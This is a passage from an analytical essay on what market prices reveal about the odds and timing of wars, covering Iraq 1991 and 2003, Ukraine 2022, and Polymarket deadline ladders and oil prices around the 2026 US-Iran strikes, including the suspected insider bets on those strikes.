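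The first night of bombing left the Saudi oil fields intact, and the US government announced that it would sell oil from its emergency stocks. The implied probability of the disaster outcome immediately fell to almost nothing, and oil returned to roughly its pre-crisis price. Option prices had given a fair description of how large the effect might be in either direction. They were little help in judging whether war would come, because a quick victory and a peaceful withdrawal both belonged to the low-price hump of the distribution. They were even less help in predicting when, because the options expired monthly and a distribution for a whole month can't identify a day.

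Melick and Thomas also describe their probabilities as "martingale equivalent", meaning risk-neutral. Their probability of disaster therefore includes a risk premium and was probably higher than traders' actual forecast.

### Iraq, 2003

Leigh and colleagues used the "Saddam Security", their name for a contract on the Irish betting exchange Tradesports that paid $10 if Saddam Hussein was no longer leader of Iraq by a stated date. They took prices from late September to 6 February for the December 2002, March 2003 and June 2003 contracts.

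When contracts on the same event have different end dates, their prices show how traders see the risk in each period. If the March contract costs $4.50 and the June contract $7.50 (again invented), traders put the chance of his removal at 0.45 by the end of March and 0.30 between April and June. If he survives March, the chance that he falls in the next three months is 0.30 divided by 0.55, or about 0.55. Modern prediction markets work the same way with many more dates.

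Prices of the contracts on Saddam's fall moved closely together and separated only when one contract neared expiry. News in those months therefore changed traders' views on whether he would fall much more than their views on when. The June contract traded at 80 percent of its full payout on 25 September, 37 percent on 21 November, after Iraq had let weapons inspectors back in, and 75 percent on 6 February.

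The market was tiny, with total turnover of about $163,000 across the three contracts, compared with $900 billion for S&P 500 futures in January 2003 alone. Leigh and colleagues checked the prices against the daily odds of invasion that the journalist William Saletan published in *Slate*. Saletan did not look at markets and did not know that people were betting on the war. The two series had a correlation of 0.88, which is good evidence that the contract followed the news sensibly.

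The contract reacted to war news more slowly than oil prices did, though. Comparing daily changes, Leigh and colleagues found that a move in the contract from no chance of war to certainty went with a rise of only $5.38 in oil on the same day. The rise came to $10.01 when they also counted the contract's moves over the next two trading days.

That figure is one of several behind the estimate that war would add about $10 to a barrel. Comparing price levels instead of changes gave $9.17, and changes over five days gave $11.24. Using Saletan's odds to filter out noise in the contract gave $12 to $14, with wide margins of error. A strike in Venezuela was also pushing up oil prices that winter, and the researchers allowed for it with the yield on bonds of the Venezuelan state oil company. The June contract never traded below 37 percent or above 80, so the full $10 estimate extrapolates beyond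 the observed range.

Oil futures showed that investors expected the disruption to end within about a year. War added about $11 to the price of oil for immediate delivery, $5 for delivery in June 2003, $2 for delivery at the end of that year, and nothing for delivery after that.

The estimated damage to shares was much larger, with a move from no war to certain war lowering the S&P 500 by about 15 percent, far more than a temporary oil shock could explain. To see what lay behind that average, the three researchers used share options to estimate the distribution of possible index levels, without assuming its shape. An investor who buys one call option at 890 and one at 910, and sells two at 900, is paid only if the index finishes between 890 and 910. The cost of this combination is therefore the price of a bet on that range, and repeating the calculation at every level gives the full distribution.

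Leigh and colleagues compared the distributions on days when war seemed likely with those on days when it didn't, and treated the difference as the effect of war. They assumed that war added its own uncertainty to the market's usual uncertainty. The estimated effect was lopsided, with a 70 percent chance that war would lower share prices by up to 15 percent, a 20 percent chance of a loss between 15 and 30 percent, and a 10 percent chance of a larger loss. They noted that once war was certain and share prices reflected the average loss, shares would have a 70 percent chance of rising over the next three to four months.

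Rigobon and Sack measured the effect of war risk by comparing how markets moved together on ordinary days and on days with heavy war news, such as the day Colin Powell presented evidence on Iraq to the UN Security Council. They did not have to judge whether the news made war more or less likely, because the extra joint movement was enough to identify the effect. War risk accounted for a considerable part of the movement in oil, shares, bonds and the dollar. Their results did not rely on the contract Leigh and colleagues used, and they support that team's findings on which way prices moved. They can't be used to check the odds, because the method doesn't estimate the probability of war.

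On the evening of 17 March President George W. Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country. By then there was little doubt that war was coming. Justin Wolfers, one of the three researchers, estimated that US share prices already reflected about 95 percent of the war's effect by the middle of the month (The Harvard Crimson, *Study Finds Heavy Cost of War*). Shares had reached their lowest close of the year on 11 March, according to *Stocks and War*, a 2011 blog post by the investor Elfenbein. The S&P 500 rose 3.5 percent on 17 March, the day diplomacy at the UN collapsed, and another 1.3 percent in the two days between the ultimatum and the first strikes. Oil dropped from about $35 to about $30 over the same two days and was below $27 by 21 March.

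The most likely reason for this reversal is that the ultimatum settled whether and when war would start, while investors were growing more hopeful that it would be less severe. Oil ended up slightly below $27.50, the price that Leigh and colleagues' estimates implied if there were no war.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2009) returned to the case with later data in *Using Markets to Inform Policy* and found that the link between war news and prices had continued to hold after their first study ended. The war's immediate consequences then turned out better than investors had expected, and the industries most sensitive to war news recovered, including airlines and technology firms, which had been among the hardest hit. The recovery doesn't prove that the earlier forecast of a 15 percent loss was a mistake, since that forecast included a 70 percent chance of a milder outcome.

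The contract's wording also mattered. American troops did not take Baghdad until 9 April, so the March contract expired worthless, and a trader who had used it to bet on a March invasion would have lost the whole stake even though the war began that month.

Amihud and Wohl, in *Political news and stock prices*, found that once the fighting had begun, a rise in the contract went with higher share prices, cheaper oil and a stronger dollar against the euro. Before the war, a ten-point rise had gone with a $1 increase in the price of a barrel of oil. The paper cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that a quick victory would cost the United States $99 billion and a prolonged war $1.9 trillion.

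### Ukraine, 2022

In February 2022, with Russian troops massed around Ukraine, news organisations reported that US officials considered 16 February a likely day for an invasion. The date was an intelligence forecast, and Russia had set no such deadline. Brent crude closed above $96 on 14 February, its highest close in more than seven years. The next day, when Russia said that some of its troops were returning to base, Brent fell about 3 percent and US shares rose 1.6 percent. Russia did not invade until 24 February.

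Investors who sold oil when the date began to look wrong were right that Russia would not invade on 16 February 2022, but it invaded eight days later. The missed date was weak evidence of peace, since an attacker that wants surprise avoids the expected day. The US warnings were still useful, because an eight-day error hardly matters to somebody deciding whether to leave Kyiv, though it matters a great deal to somebody holding a contract that expires on the 16th.

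Economania's *The Russo-Ukrainian Crisis*, Marcell Granát's summary of research with three colleagues, argues that share prices started to reflect the risk of war on 6 January 2022, about 50 days before it broke out. The researchers treated each country's share index at the outbreak as its wartime value. They then looked for when the indices had begun to move towards those values, with the indices of the countries that stood to lose most falling fastest. They estimated the starting date with a model that has two states, one in which the gap between an index and its wartime value has no influence on prices and one in which its influence grows.

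The test is clever, but it uses the war's later effect on share prices to define the direction in which investors were supposedly moving beforehand, so anything else that hit the same countries in January would look like foresight. On 5 January the Federal Reserve published minutes that led investors to expect faster rises in US interest rates, and shares fell around the world. Countries with risky markets tend to suffer more from both more expensive credit and a nearby war. The result shows that share prices drifted in the direction the war later took them, but it is weaker evidence that fear of war caused the drift.

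The St. Louis Fed's *Financial Market Reactions to the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* concludes that markets did not completely anticipate the war. Oil prices rose by about 35 percent between 21 February and 8 March 2022, which is consistent with investors having priced in only part of the war beforehand.

Moscow's main share index stood near 3,790 at the end of 2021, near 3,390 on 18 February, and near 2,060 at the close on the day of the invasion. If war risk explains the whole decline, investors put the probability of war on 18 February at 400/1,730, or 0.23. Starting instead from the index's peak of about 4,290 in October 2021, before most of the reports of a Russian build-up, gives 0.40. These estimates suggest that investors took the threat seriously but thought peace more likely, much as bondholders in Stockholm had in 1940. Both depend on the first day's close being the right price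 for Russian shares in wartime. That could be tested only briefly, because the Moscow exchange stopped trading shares after the next day and stayed shut for almost a month, as London's had for five months in 1914.

Investors kept revising their view of the damage after the invasion. According to the St. Louis Fed, reactions were stronger in the second week than in the first, when many still hoped for a quick end, and prices then generally peaked and began to fall back. Neuenkirch, Repko and Weber (2023), in *Hawks and Doves*, tracked US and European shares, oil, gas and wheat against daily war news from 24 February to 12 July. For roughly the first six weeks, news of Western arms, money and sanctions had a negative or at best weak effect on markets, apparently because investors saw it as a step towards a bigger war. After Ukraine drove Russian forces back from Kyiv in early April, investors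 treated the same kind of news as a good sign. Their view of the war had changed, and they could not have priced in the new view on 23 February, the day before the invasion.

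## Prediction markets that list several deadlines

Leigh and colleagues had only three contracts to estimate when investors expected the Iraq war. For 2026, Polymarket listed 63 contracts on whether the United States would strike Iran, with deadlines from 11 January to 31 December. Such a set, called a deadline ladder, combines forecasts of whether and when the event will happen. Fan and colleagues separated the two forecasts using every trade on the platform from November 2022 to September 2026, and found that prices were far more informative about whether a strike or ceasefire would happen than about when.

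### How a contract trades and settles

Each Polymarket contract has a Yes share and a No share. Anyone can exchange one dollar, in a digital token pegged to the dollar, for one of each. When the contract settles, the winning share pays a dollar and the other pays nothing. If one trader offers 20 cents for Yes and another offers 80 cents for No, the platform uses their combined dollar to create a new pair. Two traders selling a Yes share and a No share can do the reverse, which destroys the pair.

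Polymarket matches orders itself and then records each trade on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read. The ledger shows the price, the size and the two accounts, but not who owns them. Researchers can therefore follow every account through all the contracts on a question, which is impossible with oil futures.

A written rule in each contract defines what counts as the event. Once the outcome is known or the deadline has passed, someone proposes a result to UMA, a system that accepts the proposal unless another participant disputes it within a set time. Holders of UMA's tokens vote on disputed proposals. Because this process can take a while, Fan and colleagues dated each event by the first web report that satisfied the contract's rule.

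A contract with a shorter window costs less. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), by Michelle Kendler-Kretsch and David Szakonyi, compares 56 contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025. Yes shares cost 10 cents on average for a particular day, 25 cents for a window of up to a week and 43 cents for anything longer. All three prices could be right, so a price is hard to interpret without knowing its window.

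### Splitting a price into whether and when

A strike by 28 February is also a strike by 31 December, so the later contract should never be cheaper. Prices on Polymarket rarely break this rule. On only 0.6 percent of the days that Fan and colleagues examined did a later date cost more than 2 cents less than an earlier one, and they smoothed out such cases. They then wrote the chance that an event happens by date d as:

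F(d) = π × G(d)

Here π is the chance that the event happens by the last listed deadline, and G(d) is the chance that it happens by date d if it happens by that deadline.

On 21 February 2026, a week before the attack, contracts on a US strike on Iran cost 20 cents for a strike by 28 February, 63 cents for one by 31 March and 75 cents for one by 31 December. So π was 0.75, and G was 0.27 (0.20/0.75) for 28 February and 0.84 (0.63/0.75) for 31 March. Traders thought a strike was likely by the end of March but unlikely within the week. The strike settled 18 of the contracts open on 21 February as Yes, and of these only the 8 with dates at the end of March or later had cost more than 50 cents that day.

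Subtracting one price from the next gives a chance of 0.20 for the last week of February, 0.43 for March and 0.12 for the rest of the year. Spread evenly over the days, that is about 3.1 percent a day in late February, 2.5 percent in March and 0.1 percent afterwards. Trump's ultimatum of 19 February was due to run out between 1 and 6 March, but these prices show no sign that traders took it literally and expected no attack before then. The three dates are too far apart to show whether traders expected an attack just after it ran out.

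The same conversion to a daily chance makes it possible to compare prices quoted weeks apart.

| Date of the price | Strike by | Price | Implied chance per day | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | 31 January | 0.78 | 8.5% | No |
| 30 January | 28 February | about 0.60 | 3.1% | Yes |
| 21 February | 28 February | 0.20 | 3.1% | Yes |
| 27 February | 28 February | 0.07 | 4 to 7% | Yes |

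The range in the last row depends on whether one or two days were left. The price for 28 February fell from about 60 cents to 7 in four weeks, but the implied daily chance of an attack did not fall. The price dropped because fewer days remained, so the drop was not a sign that the danger was passing. Traders in mid-January thought an attack on any given day nearly three times as likely as they did a week before it came, so the January price was a false alarm, at least about the date.

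To measure how informative prices are, Fan and colleagues used the log score, the base-2 logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Doubling that probability raises the score by one bit. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the score of a ladder splits exactly into a part for π and a part for G.

For the three prices of 21 February alone, the "whether" part is log₂ 0.75, or −0.42, and the "when" part is log₂ 0.27, or −1.91. The baseline for timing is a forecaster who also gives a 0.75 chance of a strike by the end of the year but thinks every day equally risky. This forecaster gives a 0.03 chance of a strike by 28 February, which makes G 0.04 and the "when" part −4.62. The prices on 21 February therefore carried about 2.7 bits of information about the date of the strike.

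That was an unusually good day. Across 282 ladders and 12,573 daily readings, prices gave 0.25 bits a day about whether the event would happen, beyond the base rate of similar cases, and 0.04 bits about when. Timing thus made up about an eighth of the information in prices, and 96 percent of that timing information came from days when traders already put π at 0.5 or more. When π was below 0.2, the dates implied by prices were worse forecasts than assuming every day was equally risky.

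### Prices before 208 events

The studies that start from a list of wars cannot count false alarms, as the section on large samples explained. Fan and colleagues used two samples. The ladder readings avoid this flaw because they include ladders whose event never happened. The other sample contains only events that happened, so it measures recall. It has 208 conflict-related events with no announced date, such as strikes, ceasefires, meetings and sanctions, and, for comparison, 51 interest-rate decisions by five central banks. For each event, Fan and colleagues followed the most heavily traded contract that settled as Yes and counted the forecast as right if the contract's price was at least 0.5.

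One day before the first report, prices were right about 109 of the 193 events whose contracts were already trading, or 56 percent. They were right about all 51 central-bank decisions. A week ahead, they were right about 43 percent of the events and 98 percent of the central-bank decisions.

The gap shows how much a fixed date helps, but it isn't a fair comparison of forecasting skill. The day before a central bank meets, traders only have to guess its decision, and banks usually give strong hints. For a strike, they must also guess the day. Company earnings also have a known date, and prediction markets correctly predicted 78 percent of them a day ahead, compared with 62 percent for analysts, according to City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*

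Traders foresaw talks well but were about equally poor at foreseeing strikes and ceasefires. The median price one day ahead was 0.97 for the 61 talks, meetings and calls, 0.76 for the 18 sanctions and diplomatic measures, and 0.32 for the 49 military strikes and the 22 ceasefires. Governments usually announce a meeting or let its date slip beforehand, but they hide plans for an air raid. For ultimatums, the low price for ceasefires matters as much as the low price for strikes, because a ceasefire is one way for the target or the issuer to back out.

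Prices also depended on how far away the contract's deadline was. A day before the event, the median price was 0.10 for contracts expiring within a day after it and 0.78 for those expiring 90 days or more after it. In 72 cases, traders could choose between at least two deadlines for the same event. The nearest deadline, typically about two days after the event, had a median price of 0.43, and the farthest, about five weeks after it, had a median price of 0.72. After allowing for volume, age and the distance to the deadline, Fan and colleagues still found that contracts on talks cost 37 cents more than contracts on strikes.

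A ladder also implies a date for the event, which is the first deadline whose contract costs at least 50 cents. Of the 50 events with a suitable ladder, 8 had no deadline that expensive. For the other 42, the implied date fell a median of 18 days after the real one, and only 11 were within three days. Prices also sometimes implied a date that was too early. Fan and colleagues looked at 180 contracts that expired as No in the 90 days before an event, and 35 of them had closed at 50 cents or more on some day. None was still that expensive a day before it expired.

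### Warnings from one contract and from the whole ladder

A news report usually quotes one contract. Suppose that on 21 February someone wanted to know the chance of a strike within two weeks and had only the three prices above. The first contract covering that whole period was the one for 31 March, at 0.63, but its price also covers the three weeks after 7 March. Interpolating between 0.20 for 28 February and 0.63 for 31 March, assuming equal risk on each day in between, gives about 0.33 for a strike by 7 March. Fan and colleagues applied this method to all their ladders, with a seven-day horizon.

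An event followed 494 of the 12,573 readings within seven days. In the table, any probability of at least 0.5 counts as a warning, and the last two columns are calculated from the shares.

| Source of the warning | Recall | Precision | Warnings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One contract | 43.5% | 24.1% | about 890 | about 680 |
| Whole ladder | 18.8% | 44.5% | about 210 | about 115 |

The ladder raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than four out of five events, partly because its probabilities are lower and seldom reach the 0.5 threshold. A fairer comparison sets each threshold so that both methods detect half of the events. Precision is then 26.5 percent for the ladder and 21.1 percent for the single contract. This is a real improvement from a simple calculation using prices on the same page, but about three in four of the ladder's warnings are still false.

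The difference is clearer in the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. The ladder scored 0.033 and the single contract 0.062. A forecaster who quoted 3.9 percent every day, the actual frequency of events, would have scored about 0.038. So a single price, read as the chance of an event this week, did worse than no market at all, and the ladder did only a little better than the base rate. (The single price is not a bad forecast of what the contract asks. It is a bad answer to a different question.)

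Fan and colleagues also tried π alone, which gave the worst warnings because it contains no date. They tried a machine-learning model trained on other ladders too, but it did not beat reading the prices directly.

### How firm the timing result is

The main weakness is that the sample contains fewer independent cases than it seems to. The 338 ladders in the full data come from only 45 storylines, one of which is the whole confrontation between the United States and Iran. When Fan and colleagues allowed for this, the timing information cut the forecaster's average error, measured by the log score, by 9 percent, with a range of −7 to 26 percent that includes zero. Against a comparison forecaster who also knows how quickly such events usually happen, the gain was 18 percent, with a range of 8 to 26. For information about whether an event will happen, the range was 23 to 37 percent. It is therefore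 fairly safe to say that prices carry less information about dates than about whether an event will happen, but the estimated share of an eighth is not exact.

The event times come from an AI agent that searched the web for the earliest qualifying report. It searched twice for each event, and the two answers were within five minutes of each other only about half the time. A third search settled disagreements, and the researchers dropped 47 events because the times still differed by more than six hours or the events failed other checks. For 157 of 353 contracts, the price jumped to nearly a dollar before the report the agent found, with a median lead of three hours.

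Prices correctly predicted 56 percent of events a day ahead, 64 percent six hours ahead and 78 percent one minute ahead. Some of that rise may come from informed trading, and some may come from ordinary traders reacting to news that the searches missed. An error of a few hours in the timing of the news would have much less effect on the figures for a day or a week ahead.

Another limit is that 76 of the 208 events had no contract until the final week, so there are no earlier prices to test for early warning. Platforms add contracts once a crisis is in the news. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), whose writer built Google's internal prediction market, likewise concludes that the platforms help people monitor known risks but not detect new ones.

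### Bets placed just before the strikes

Six newly created Polymarket accounts bought the 28 February contract for as little as 10 cents a share in the hours before the bombing of Iran and made about $1.2 million between them, according to *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026). One account, Magamyman, placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price was 17 cents, and made about $553,000. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) also reports a surge in bets on the war about an hour before it began.

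Similar bets had preceded the strike of 21 June 2025. Eight accounts bought contracts for that weekend and the following Monday at 35 cents or less, mostly in the hours before the bombers struck, and made $1.8 million. Four of the eight won on virtually every trade and sold almost nothing before settlement, whereas a trader without inside knowledge would usually take some profit as the price rises. The US Air Force had sent decoy bombers in another direction, so the hour of the attack was hard to guess from public information.

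These cases look like leaks, but two such clusters could arise by chance among thousands of contracts, so two teams searched the whole platform. Mitts and Ofir scored each account-contract pair on five signals, including bet size, timing and profit. They flagged 210,718 pairs between February 2024 and February 2026, which won 69.9 percent of the time and made about $143 million more than expected.

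The win rate is weaker evidence of insider trading than it seems, because profit is one of the five signals and the screen therefore favours winners. Mitts and Ofir's comparison with random chance corrects for this only if the random trades went through the same screen. The number of flagged cases is also implausibly high for insiders, at more than two for each of the 93,000 contracts examined, with an average excess profit of about $680. Most flagged traders were probably skilled or lucky. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that they cannot rule out coincidence, since they cannot see what the traders knew.

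The Anti-Corruption Data Collective measured how often longshots won, defining a longshot as a bet of at least $2,500 placed within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. Of all 66,425 longshots, 14 percent won. The rate was 23.5 percent for elections and 52 percent for military contracts, although bets at those prices should win at most 35 percent of the time. In the last twelve hours before military contracts closed, winning longshots outnumbered losing ones in five of the six two-hour periods.

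This is the strongest statistical evidence of informed trading on military contracts, because luck alone can hardly explain a category in which most longshots win. But three features of the test inflate the figure. One strike settles many contracts, so a few events can account for most of the wins. Bets on No also count, so someone who bought No at 22 cents during the January alarm over Iran would count as a successful longshot bettor without having any secret information. The collective also measured time back from when Polymarket settled the contract, which comes after the event, so some of the late bets may have followed the first rumours on social media.

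In a follow-up, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* describes 152 accounts that specialised in military contracts and won more than $8 million. The journalist Douglas Gillison reported that their average win rate was 97.2 percent, and that the collective accepts luck as a possible explanation for some. Luck is possible because the collective selected only accounts that had won at least three in four of their longshot bets. If each of the 12,355 accounts in the data had placed a single longshot, about 1,700 would have perfect records by chance. The more useful finding is that large professional traders and automated accounts bought after these accounts did, before the strikes of June 2025 and February 2026, which spread whatever the early buyers knew into the price.

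### Whether informed traders improve the forecast

If insiders trade, watching them should help predict an attack. To test this, Fan and colleagues also applied their split to the profit on each trade. Someone who bought 100 Yes shares in the 28 February contract at 20 cents made $80 when the strike came. With π at 0.75 and G at 0.27, the formula assigns $6.67 of that to being right that a strike would happen and $73.33 to being right about when. If the strike had come in March, the buyer would have lost $20, with the same $6.67 gain offset by a $26.67 loss on the date.

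Across 9.3 million trades, gains and losses from betting on when events would happen totaled $836 million, compared with $662 million from betting on whether they would happen. Most of the money therefore changed hands over timing, which prices predicted worst. Between 7 and 11 percent of the accounts active in at least ten deadline ladders seemed to have skill at timing, and the top 1 percent of accounts that profited from timing took 80 percent of those profits.

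Yet their trades did not improve the forecast. Fan and colleagues predicted whether an event would happen within three days, first from current prices alone and then after adding the net purchases of the skilled accounts, new accounts and the largest accounts over the previous 24 hours. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the forecast scored 0.935 with prices alone and 0.923 with the purchases added.

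This result is compatible with the evidence of leaks. The test reads prices once a day, at midnight, so the last reading before the news will nearly always miss an account that first trades 71 minutes beforehand. A handful of leaks would also barely affect an average over hundreds of ladders. And if other traders copy informed buyers within minutes, the price already reflects what those buyers know. The Jerusalem Post reports a study by Roberto Gómez-Cram and three colleagues that found about 3 percent of traders account for most of the movement in prices towards the right answer. Both results can hold, because anyone who sees the price benefits from what the 3 percent know without having to identify them.

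The leaks came too late to be a useful warning. The price of the 28 February contract rose from 7 cents the day before the news to 17 cents about an hour before it. Although the price more than doubled, no reasonable rule would have triggered a warning at 17 cents after not triggering one at 78 cents in January. Insiders also profit most when they buy at a low price, so they have a reason to wait and to keep the price low.

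Prosecutions may now reduce this source of information further. In April 2026 US prosecutors charged an army sergeant, Gannon Van Dyke, with using classified information to make $409,881 on thirteen trades about the removal of Venezuela's president, according to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026). He pleaded not guilty and has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to ABC News' *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026). In August the Israeli site NEWSru.co.il, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that prosecutors were preparing charges against a serviceman suspected of making over $1 million from bets on Iran and Venezuela. The platform has also given the authorities many traders' names, according to Tupikova's *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (2026).

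Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once said insider trading was inevitable and had "a lot of benefits", Quartz reported. It can make prices more accurate, but before the two strikes on Iran it gave people watching the market only hours of warning at best.

### Fake trades and disputed outcomes

Some trades are wash trades, in which one person, or several people cooperating, take both sides of the trade, perhaps to make a contract look busy. These trades leave the traders' positions unchanged but may move the last recorded price. Fan and colleagues removed them with a method that first scores each account by how much of its trading ended with a closed position. It then moves each account's score towards the average score of the accounts it trades with, repeating this until the scores settle, so that groups who trade mostly among themselves stand out.

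They flagged 13.8 percent of the shares traded in the contracts they studied. The researchers who devised the method had estimated the share at nearly 25 percent of all past volume on Polymarket. One of them, the economist Rajiv Sethi, has also written about the Iran bets, and in *Trading on Violence* he calls insider trading on these platforms "a dog-bites-man type of story".

Heavy trading volume is a poor sign that a price is reliable. Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Geopolitics Wagers Reach Record as Iran War Escalates* (2026) reports that bets on geopolitics reached $425 million in the week the war began, up from $164 million the week before. But in Fan and colleagues' data, prices on more heavily traded contracts did not signal events any earlier. Asterisk's analysis of about 6,800 contracts on useful questions found that higher volume was associated with greater accuracy only for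 contracts that lasted 90 days or more. It also found that accuracy on useful questions has not improved since early 2025.

The 7-cent price on 27 February is only a rough figure, as very low prices tend to be. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, found that the gap between buying and selling quotes, relative to price, is about ten times as wide for the cheapest tenth of contracts as for US shares.

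When the outcome of a contract is disputed, its settlement can also depend on a vote by token holders. By 8 April 2026 traders had bet more than $170 million on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran, and Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) describes a dispute over how to settle the contracts. While a dispute lasts, the price reflects how traders expect the token holders to decide, so it shouldn't be read as the chance of peace. Such cases seem rare, since the outcomes that Fan and colleagues worked out from web reports matched Polymarket's in 345 of 351 contracts. But an ultimatum tends to end in the kind of ambiguous partial agreement that leads to disputes.

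### What other calibration studies found

Most studies of calibration are more favourable than Fan and colleagues' results on recall. Both can be right, because well-calibrated prices can still have poor recall. *The Price is (Almost) Right*, a 2026 Princeton thesis on 188,509 Polymarket contracts, found more forecasting skill in politics than in any other subject. For scheduled events, Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026) reports that Kalshi's prices had a perfect record on the day before the Federal Reserve's meetings.

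However, low error scores can mislead. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, an analysis of 7,661 contracts, reports an average Brier score of 0.025 one day before the outcome, far better than the 0.15 to 0.20 that expert forecasters have achieved on geopolitical questions, with the caveat that the experts' questions were harder. In the ladder results, even a constant forecast of 3.9 percent would have scored 0.038.

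The main fault these studies find is that prices sit too close to 50 cents. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) uses 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. It models the true log odds of an outcome as the log odds implied by the price, multiplied by a slope that would be 1 if prices were well calibrated. For political contracts on Kalshi a week before the outcome, the slope was 1.83, so a price of 70 cents meant a chance of about 83 percent, and a price of 20 cents meant about 7 percent. On Polymarket the average political slope was 1.45, so a price of 20 cents meant about 12 percent. The Princeton thesis found the same pattern on Polymarket, and both studies found it was stronger further from the outcome.

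It is doubtful that this correction should be applied to an ultimatum. On 21 February it would have improved the forecast of a strike by December, raising it from 75 to about 83 percent, but worsened the forecast of a strike within the week, lowering it from 20 to 12 percent. This is only one case, but Le's political category includes elections, whose results nobody can leak a day early. In military contracts, the large longshots won more often than their prices implied, through some unknown mixture of leaks, luck and shared outcomes. A trader who marked down every low-priced contract on an attack would be relying on a pattern from other kinds of question.

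## Oil and shares through the Iran deadlines of 2026

The bombing of Iran on 28 February 2026 started a war with many more deadlines. Over the next eight months Trump threatened Iran's power plants, postponed the attack three times, agreed to a ceasefire, extended it, declared an interim agreement over and threatened new strikes just before the US midterm elections. Oil traded almost every weekday, so Brent's price shows how traders reacted at each step.

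The table gives Brent's closing prices shortly before and after each date, except for the 8 July price, which is from midday. Prices marked "about" are calculated from reported percentage changes. The table leaves out a deadline of 11 July because fighting had resumed three days earlier.

| Deadline | Brent before | Brent after | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deal within 10 to 15 days of 19 February | $72.48 (27 February) | $81.49 (3 March) | Force on 28 February |
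| Reopen the strait within 48 hours of 21 March | $112.19 (20 March) | about $100 (23 March) | Extended by five days |
| End of the five-day pause, 27 March | $108.01 (26 March) | $112.57 (27 March) | Extended to 6 April |
| 6 April, 8 p.m. | $109.03 (2 April) | little changed (6 April) | Extended by a day |
| 7 April, 8 p.m. | about $109 (7 April) | $94.75 (8 April) | Two-week ceasefire |
| End of the ceasefire, about 22 April | $90.38 (17 April) | $105.07 (23 April) | Extended with no new date |
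| End of 60 days of talks, mid-August | about $72 (6 July) | $77.30 (8 July) | US strikes on 7 July |
| Possible strike on 25 October | above $117 (23 October) | $92.76 (11 November) | Trump held off |

### The attack and the closed strait

Brent crude rose before the bombing began on Saturday 28 February. It closed at $63.76 on 15 January, when remarks by Trump had made an attack look less likely, and at $72.48 on Friday 27 February, up more than 2 percent that day. It reached $81.49 on the Tuesday after the bombing began and $92.69 by the end of that week.

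If $63.76 is the price without an attack, Tuesday's price implies that traders put the chance of an attack at 49%, and the following Friday's price implies 30%. Neither figure is reliable, since other news also moved oil in those six weeks, but both suggest that traders took the threat seriously.

Markets were much less prepared for what Iran did next. According to *Agentic AI Orchestration of Heterogeneous Economic Models* (2026), attacks on merchant ships effectively closed the strait within days, and the closure was formally acknowledged on 2 March. War-risk insurance roughly doubled, to about $250,000 for one supertanker voyage. Brent ended March at $118, so a trader who had foreseen the bombing but sold three days after it, on the Tuesday, would have missed a further rise of almost $37.

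Shares fell more gradually. The S&P 500 lost 1.74 percent on 26 March, which The Deep Dive's *Oil Prices Shrug Off Trump's Second Iran Deadline Extension* (2026) calls its steepest one-day fall since the war began, so the index did not fall as far even on the first day of trading after the bombing.

### Three extensions and a ceasefire

On Saturday 21 March Trump gave Iran 48 hours to open the strait fully and threatened to destroy its power plants if it did not. The threat was still in force when Asian markets traded on Monday, and Japan's main index fell 3.5 percent and South Korea's 6.5 percent. European shares were down by as much as 2 percent when Trump announced a five-day pause. Kageyama and Ott report in *Markets shoot higher and oil futures sink* that oil then fell by as much as 10 percent, while French shares went from a loss to a gain of 1.2 percent and S&P 500 futures rose 1.3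 percent. Brent ended the day down nearly 11 percent, at about $100.

Investors had learned from the tariff disputes to buy when Trump retreated. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump's trillion-dollar TACO that wasn't*, estimates that nearly $2 trillion moved within minutes. But unlike removing a tariff, which one government can do alone, reopening the strait required Iran's cooperation. Within hours, Iranian state media denied that any talks had taken place.

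On Thursday 26 March, a day before the pause was due to end, Trump extended it by ten days, to 8 p.m. on Monday 6 April. Oil dipped briefly, then recovered. The next day Brent closed at $112.57, higher than before the first pause.

Over the Easter weekend Trump moved the deadline again, by one day, and added bridges to the list of targets. *Wall Street knows something about Trump and Iran* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the S&P 500 and crude oil as little changed that Monday morning. Mediators were pressing for a 45-day ceasefire, and Iran's foreign ministry called a short truce illogical.

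Trump announced a two-week ceasefire shortly before the deadline on 7 April and said Iran would open the strait immediately. Brent fell more than 13 percent the next day, to $94.75, and US crude fell more than 16 percent. These were the largest one-day falls since April 2020.

Traders may have thought a ceasefire as likely as not, even though Brent fell from $109 to $94.75 when it came. At even odds, $109 would have been the average of $94.75 with a ceasefire and about $123 without one, and analysts were already warning of $120 to $150.

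Tom Kloza, an oil analyst whom Roytburg interviewed the day before, had said that oil would not fall below $100 without a real resumption of shipments, even if there was a ceasefire. Brent fell below $100 on the ceasefire alone, so he was wrong at first. But Iran kept restricting traffic, the United States blockaded Iranian ports from 13 April, and Brent was back at $105.07 by 23 April, two days after Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely.

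### Why the second extension moved oil so little

Brent fell nearly 11 percent after the first extension, on 23 March, and barely reacted to the second, three days later. The Deep Dive took this as a sign that traders no longer believed in the deadlines. Traders may instead have thought that an extension would not help get oil through the strait, or other news may have obscured the announcement's effect on the price.

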